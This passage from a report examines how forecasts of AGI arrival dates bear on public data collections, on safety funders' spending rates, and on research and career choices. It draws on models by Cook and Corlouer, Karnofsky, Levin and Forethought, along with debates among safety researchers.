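A different argument for strong copyright is that it keeps people writing. The British assessment cites a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang in which lenient rules improve AI when existing data is abundant, but hold it back when data is scarce, because creators produce less. Villalobos and colleagues think the web's text grows by at most 10% a year, while datasets have grown 2.4-fold a year. Even if a law doubled the amount of new writing, the supply of text couldn't keep up with that growth, though the law might help to maintain a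 supply of reliable news and other high-quality work.

### Building public collections

In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and agriculture. Stan cites Epoch AI's estimate to explain the wider shortage but does not report that Chinese officials used it.

Most factory measurements and medical records are not on the public web, and neither is much of the public-sector data that Britain's planned National Data Library could offer. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens of public text therefore excludes them. A hospital dataset may be valuable because nobody else has one, even if AI developers don't run out of ordinary text for decades. Officials choosing which collections to fund would learn more by finding out what data each field lacks, and what it would cost to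 collect and protect, than from a better count of web pages.

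## Allocating safety funding, people and research effort

People who fund or do AI safety work have more reason than most officials to care about the arrival date. A grant, a degree or a research project may take years to produce results, and those results achieve little if they come after the decisions they could have improved.

The best-known funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff decide how much to spend each year and how much to save. Researchers decide what to study, and students decide whether to start work or get another qualification.

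### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work, to turn out well. Each year it can pay for safety research, buy influence over how companies and governments develop AI, or save. Its capital *M* changes at the rate

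$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

where *r* is the return on savings, and *x*_R and *x*_I are spending on research and influence.

The returns to spending diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget only 15% more new influence. Research loses about 3% of its value each year. Influence loses half its value in under three years, because some AI companies fall behind and others replace them. Influence also gets more expensive as more people compete for it. Saving earns a return, but AGI might arrive before the funder has spent the money.

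Research and influence together make up "preparedness", *S*. The chance of success, *Q*, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the curve. The funder looks for the spending plan that maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(S(t))\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *d* is a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The user supplies two points on the forecast, such as the years by which AGI is 25% and 50% likely, and the program fits a curve. The model doesn't use any component estimates to forecast the date.

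The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Actual spending in 2022 was at most 3% of capital, below every figure in the table. A funder who trusted the model could conclude that it should spend more without settling on an AI timeline, but it needed a timeline to decide how much more, especially if safety is hard.

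The choice of spending model can affect the best spending rate as much as the AGI date does. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI comes soon. Cook and Corlouer's rates for a median AGI date of 2030 are at least five times as high.

Their model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for "at least five minutes", sometimes no more. The model leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which they consider its biggest weakness. More than half of the wealth in their estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month. Halving the model's starting money reduces *U* from 0.32 to 0.22.

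Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of a late warning. If the funder learns that AGI is six months away and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, *U* rises by 36%. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it rises by 56%. Part of the gain comes from being able to spend quickly, so a warning helps a funder much less if it has no projects ready.

### What a better date is worth

An extension of Cook's model estimates how much a funder gains by updating its AI timeline. It considers two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. It uses the new forecast to compare the plan that was best under the old forecast with the plan that is best under the new one.

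According to the summary of results, moving from near-certainty in the medium forecast to near-certainty in the short one raises the chance of success by 40%, and moving from short to medium raises it by 20%. In the worked example, moving from short to medium gives the larger gain.

| Forecast the funder now accepts | Success with the short-timeline plan | Success with the medium-timeline plan | Gain from switching to the right plan |
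|---|---|---|---|
| Short (median 2027) | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| Medium (median 2039) | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

The summary probably has the two directions swapped, because the largest gains in the accompanying analysis also go to people who are wrongly confident that AGI is close. This makes sense because a funder who has saved too much can still spend faster, while money already spent can't be recovered.

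Most news about timelines changes beliefs far less than a complete reversal would, and small changes in belief barely affect the result. A shift of less than ten percentage points between the forecasts brings almost no gain. Neither does moving from 40% to 60%, because a funder who is unsure already has a plan that works fairly well under both forecasts. Near the best plan, the loss from a mistake grows roughly with the square of the mistake, so if a complete reversal is worth 35%, a change a tenth as large is worth perhaps a third of 1%.

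A simpler calculation gives a similar picture. To use up its capital in *n* years at a real return *r*, a funder can spend this share of the original sum each year:

$$\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

A funder that earns a 5% return and spends down its capital in equal annual amounts can spend about 8% of its starting capital a year over 20 years, or 5.5% over 50. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, gives these figures and calls the difference "not huge". He was then helping to lead Open Philanthropy, and used the range of 20 to 50 years as a rough guide to its budget for long-term risks, including AI. The same calculation gives 13% over ten years and 23% over five. Moving the end date from 2070 to 2040 therefore changes this year's budget much less than moving it from 2040 to 2030.

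Karnofsky's reasons for the new budget were that Open Philanthropy had less money after Meta's share price fell, other funders had disappeared with FTX, and more people were applying for grants. These reasons had little to do with timelines. Open Philanthropy raised its standards so that only about 55% of its grants from the previous 18 months, by value, would have qualified. Karnofsky had seen several attempts to calculate the value of each dollar directly, but wrote that they "haven’t produced action recommendations that I believe/understand enough" to replace informal judgement.

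Spending also depends on donors' wishes and staff capacity. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, writes that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was nearing the level of spending needed to give away their money in their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy also at one point attributed its low spending on AI safety to a shortage of staff. A funder with too few people to assess grants can't do much in response to a shorter timeline until it hires more.

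### The case that dates hardly matter

Wentworth (2022) argues in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that most AGI arrival dates call for the same research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks researchers could build, test and deploy their best current idea in about 18 months at most. If AGI is further away than that, he thinks they should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred.

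Wentworth allows a longer period for training people, because a talented newcomer may need three to five years of study. He thinks that if AI timelines are longer than about five years, experienced researchers should invest heavily in recruiting and teaching, regardless of exactly how long the timelines are.

A critic replied that some ideas are worth developing only if there is plenty of time. Wentworth answered that good foundational work solves problems that many approaches share, so it tends to bring early benefits as well. If he is wrong, the difference between ten years and thirty could still change which foundational projects are worth starting.

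Wentworth wrote when most forecasters were very confident that AGI would not come within 18 months. By his rule, anyone who takes seriously Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 now has to consider its arrival date when choosing research, as well as when training people.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought research and debate about timelines might be overrated. He suspected that the most expensive projects were mainly attempts to change the arrival date, and so depended little on forecasting it. For instance, a funder might back an AI company to influence industry norms and public attitudes, which could be useful on long timelines too.

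Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, replied that some projects could absorb nearly all of the money available and would be worth the cost only if AGI were likely enough to come soon. His examples included funding a preferred AI company, buying into chip production and political spending. If a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies spending twice as much for the same result. For example, a project that costs $2 billion and would be worth $10 billion if AGI arrived in that time is worth funding when the probability is above 20%.

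Shulman added that the date affects work outside AI, because a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its value if AGI would make it irrelevant and the median arrival date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage accepted that funding an AI company was a significant counterexample. Wentworth was less persuaded. He thought a plan to buy up chips also depended only on short-range dates, because it would raise prices within months and bring in new producers within about five years.

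Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the danger has been close and large enough for years to justify an indefinite pause on developing the most powerful models, so longer timelines would not change her advice. She has also seen people drop a promising project because its benefits would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster and worse one. They were treating the median forecast as a deadline, when a project can do good before and after that date.

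Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving agrees that people plan too much around a median, but thinks better forecasts would still be very useful. Many officials who may make important decisions about AI don't expect dramatic changes soon, and he says forecasts backed by evidence have already persuaded some of them to take the risks seriously. Elmore thinks forecasts cause panic and invite arguments about details. Either could be right about a given audience, but the benefit Levin describes comes from getting people to act, so the same forecast may do little for someone who has already decided to act.

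### A two-year degree

Levin also gives an example where the date does affect a choice. A student can start a policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree makes each later year of work 40% more valuable until the end of 2036, when the advantage disappears.

If the student treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, seven years of work starting now equals five later years that are each worth 1.4 times as much. But important decisions about AI won't all be made at once. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031, yet he assigns 40% of the decisions' total importance to the period after 2036. Levin uses Greenblatt's shares and adjusts them for leverage, which is how much difference one person's work can make in each period.

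| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 |

Without the leverage adjustment, starting work immediately is worth 60 by the end of 2036 and taking the degree is worth 1.4 × 45, or 63. With the adjustment, starting work is worth 90 and the degree is still worth 63, so starting work becomes the better choice even though the dates are unchanged. The period after 2036 adds the same amount to both options.

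The degree is better if the student thinks work before 2029 will have less than 1.2 times the effect of later work, which is the break-even leverage for the early period. Levin's value of 3 comes from what he calls a crude reuse of answers to a slightly different survey question, and he says it may be totally wrong. If it is right, the degree is better only when less than about 7% of decision importance comes before 2029, assuming the total up to 2036 stays at 60%. The student would learn more from estimating leverage carefully than from following each new forecast.

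### Whether short timelines give more leverage

People who think safety work has more leverage if timelines are short usually argue that fewer people will have time to help and that today's companies and officials will still be in charge, which makes planning easier. Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, adds that switching from short-term to long-term work is easier than the reverse, although some long-term work, such as building a movement, can't be rushed at the end.

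He also points out that two people with the same forecast can disagree because they expect different levels of danger. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from AI arriving unusually early, which is a reason to concentrate on the next few years. But if catastrophe is very likely, the world may have a good chance of avoiding it only if AI takes longer to arrive, so work that takes longer to produce results may be the better choice.

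The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be afterwards, a factor the usual case omits. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, includes this factor and compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two Forethought researchers estimated the chance of avoiding each of extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures to settle differences, then multiplied these chances together.

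Both researchers gave the highest value to 2035. An early arrival makes it more likely that a small group seizes power, and a late one gives China, and therefore authoritarian government, more influence. According to their figures, someone should focus on 2027 timelines only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more than they could on 2035 timelines, using one researcher's estimates, or 54% more, using the other's.

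Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to train people or start organisations. On a slower timeline, funders might also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour that people can still control. Forethought advises that work to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided should focus on longer timelines, in which it thinks the world is more likely to survive.

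The two researchers say that making these estimates on a different day could have reversed the ranking. Applied to the student's choice, the estimates imply that the student would have to expect a risk reduction 1.5 to 1.9 times as large on the short timeline to reach leverage of 1.2, after allowing for the better future in 2035. That is much less than Levin's threefold advantage, but a lot for someone starting an entry-level job.

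Some of Forethought's examples depend more clearly on timing. Reaching out to school students, supporting politicians in junior offices and strengthening the AI safety community in China all take years to work. Plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Investing in today's leading companies also makes more sense on short timelines, since others may overtake them later.

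### Planning for the whole range

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he warns against treating uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual.

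Ord gives a one in five chance that transformative AI comes within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have much effect. Writing another book, which he had worried there was no longer time to do, therefore keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

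Ord thinks governments and universities should prepare more for AI arriving early, but that people who already work on AI risk may be putting too much of their effort into that case. One reply to his essay argues that most of those people should still focus on short timelines, because work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, whereas long-term work is often less useful if it arrives soon. Both sides accept a wide range of dates, so the disagreement is partly about leverage.

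### The components behind the date

The best research to fund also depends on what kind of AI leads to AGI. Methods for examining the inside of today's language models might not work on a very different kind of AI. In the discussion of his post, Wentworth agreed that whether something like current systems reaches AGI first is highly relevant. He thought this was the main way that timelines research produced anything useful.

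Chip supply bears on that question. Another researcher in the discussion, Adam Jermyn, imagined that humanity lost the ability to make chips. AGI would then take longer, and researchers would have time to find designs that need less computing, so today's methods would be less likely to produce it. A funder who expected a severe and lasting chip shortage would therefore have reason to support a wider range of safety research. A delay with another cause might not have the same effect.

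Growth in spending also affects how the chance of AGI arriving is spread over time. If the cost of a training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as it has recently, a $500 million run in 2026 becomes a $75 billion run in 2030. By 2032 it reaches $920 billion, more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Companies can't sustain that growth for long, so many forecasters expect growth in training compute to slow around 2030. The website Clearer Thinking lists a possible plateau in progress as one reason for uncertainty if AGI hasn't emerged by then.

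Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds five percentage points to the chance that AGI has arrived. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year through 2030 and threefold a year after that, AGI has about a 24% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, and about the same chance of arriving between 2031 and 2040. A researcher might reasonably decide to work hardest in the first four years.

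But the slowdown makes an arrival in the years after 2030 less likely without making one before 2030 more likely. In the example, with the slowdown, a project that produces results at the end of 2035 has a 65% chance of being in time, compared with 47% without it. The forecast that concentrates risk before 2030 therefore also makes a book or a PhD more worthwhile, which people who cite it as a reason for urgency can easily miss.

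### What the documents show

Open Philanthropy is the best-documented case of a funder acting on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In 2016, four years before Cotra's report, Karnofsky wrote that it was prioritizing AI risk partly because he believed transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Without that belief, he wrote, AI "would probably still be a focus area", but the belief was important to prioritizing it "as highly as we’re planning to".

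The effect of Cotra's report is less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the AI risk group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) that her 30-year median controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He recalls staff telling him that MIRI should expect decisions based on roughly that view.

People who had worked with Open Philanthropy disagreed. One researcher from a centre it had funded accepted that Open Philanthropy's overall median estimate was about 30 years, but doubted that this had "made much of a difference" to its technical grants. Another person thought Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety money at shorter timelines, because staff believed they could do more good if AI came early.

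These are mostly recollections, and the 2016 document is better evidence than any of them. It fits the replies better than Yudkowsky's account, because it shows that Karnofsky cared about the chance of an early arrival. The median can be much later even with a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years, so a report that moved only the median need not have changed his priorities. It is harder to check Yudkowsky's other complaint, that an authoritative report with a late median made other people less worried, whatever Open Philanthropy did with its own grants.

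Cotra's report could still have influenced Open Philanthropy in less visible ways. The organisation lists it among its key writings on AI, and Cotra led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By then she had shortened her timelines considerably. Her framework was also useful to people who rejected her date. Kokotajlo, for example, kept its structure but argued for a lower compute requirement.

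Anthropic's founders relied more directly on one component of timeline models, the scaling trend. Several of them had worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which describe how models steadily improve with more compute, data and parameters. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic gave this pattern as a reason to expect rapid progress and to study safety on the most capable models. If extra compute had stopped improving models, the founders would have had much less reason to build a company around training large ones. They needed to believe that the trend would continue, but they did not need a precise date for the arrival of advanced AI.

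Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety gives three forecasting assumptions as reasons for its choice of research. Its researchers think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to current training methods. They expect capabilities to improve without large jumps relative to compute and research effort, which lets them prepare for somewhat stronger systems first and leave much stronger ones until later. They also think AI could speed up AI research and leave people little time to react, so they want AI systems to help with safety work.

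The assumption of steady progress is useful only if safety researchers can keep up. Suppose a team designs safeguards for systems with up to a hundred times today's effective compute, and needs Wentworth's 18 months to deploy them. The safeguards will be ready in time if effective compute grows less than about 22-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency must therefore grow less than 4.3-fold a year. The 2024 estimate is below that limit, and both 2026 estimates are above it. If either 2026 estimate is right, the team should design safeguards for much stronger systems or find a way to deploy them sooner.
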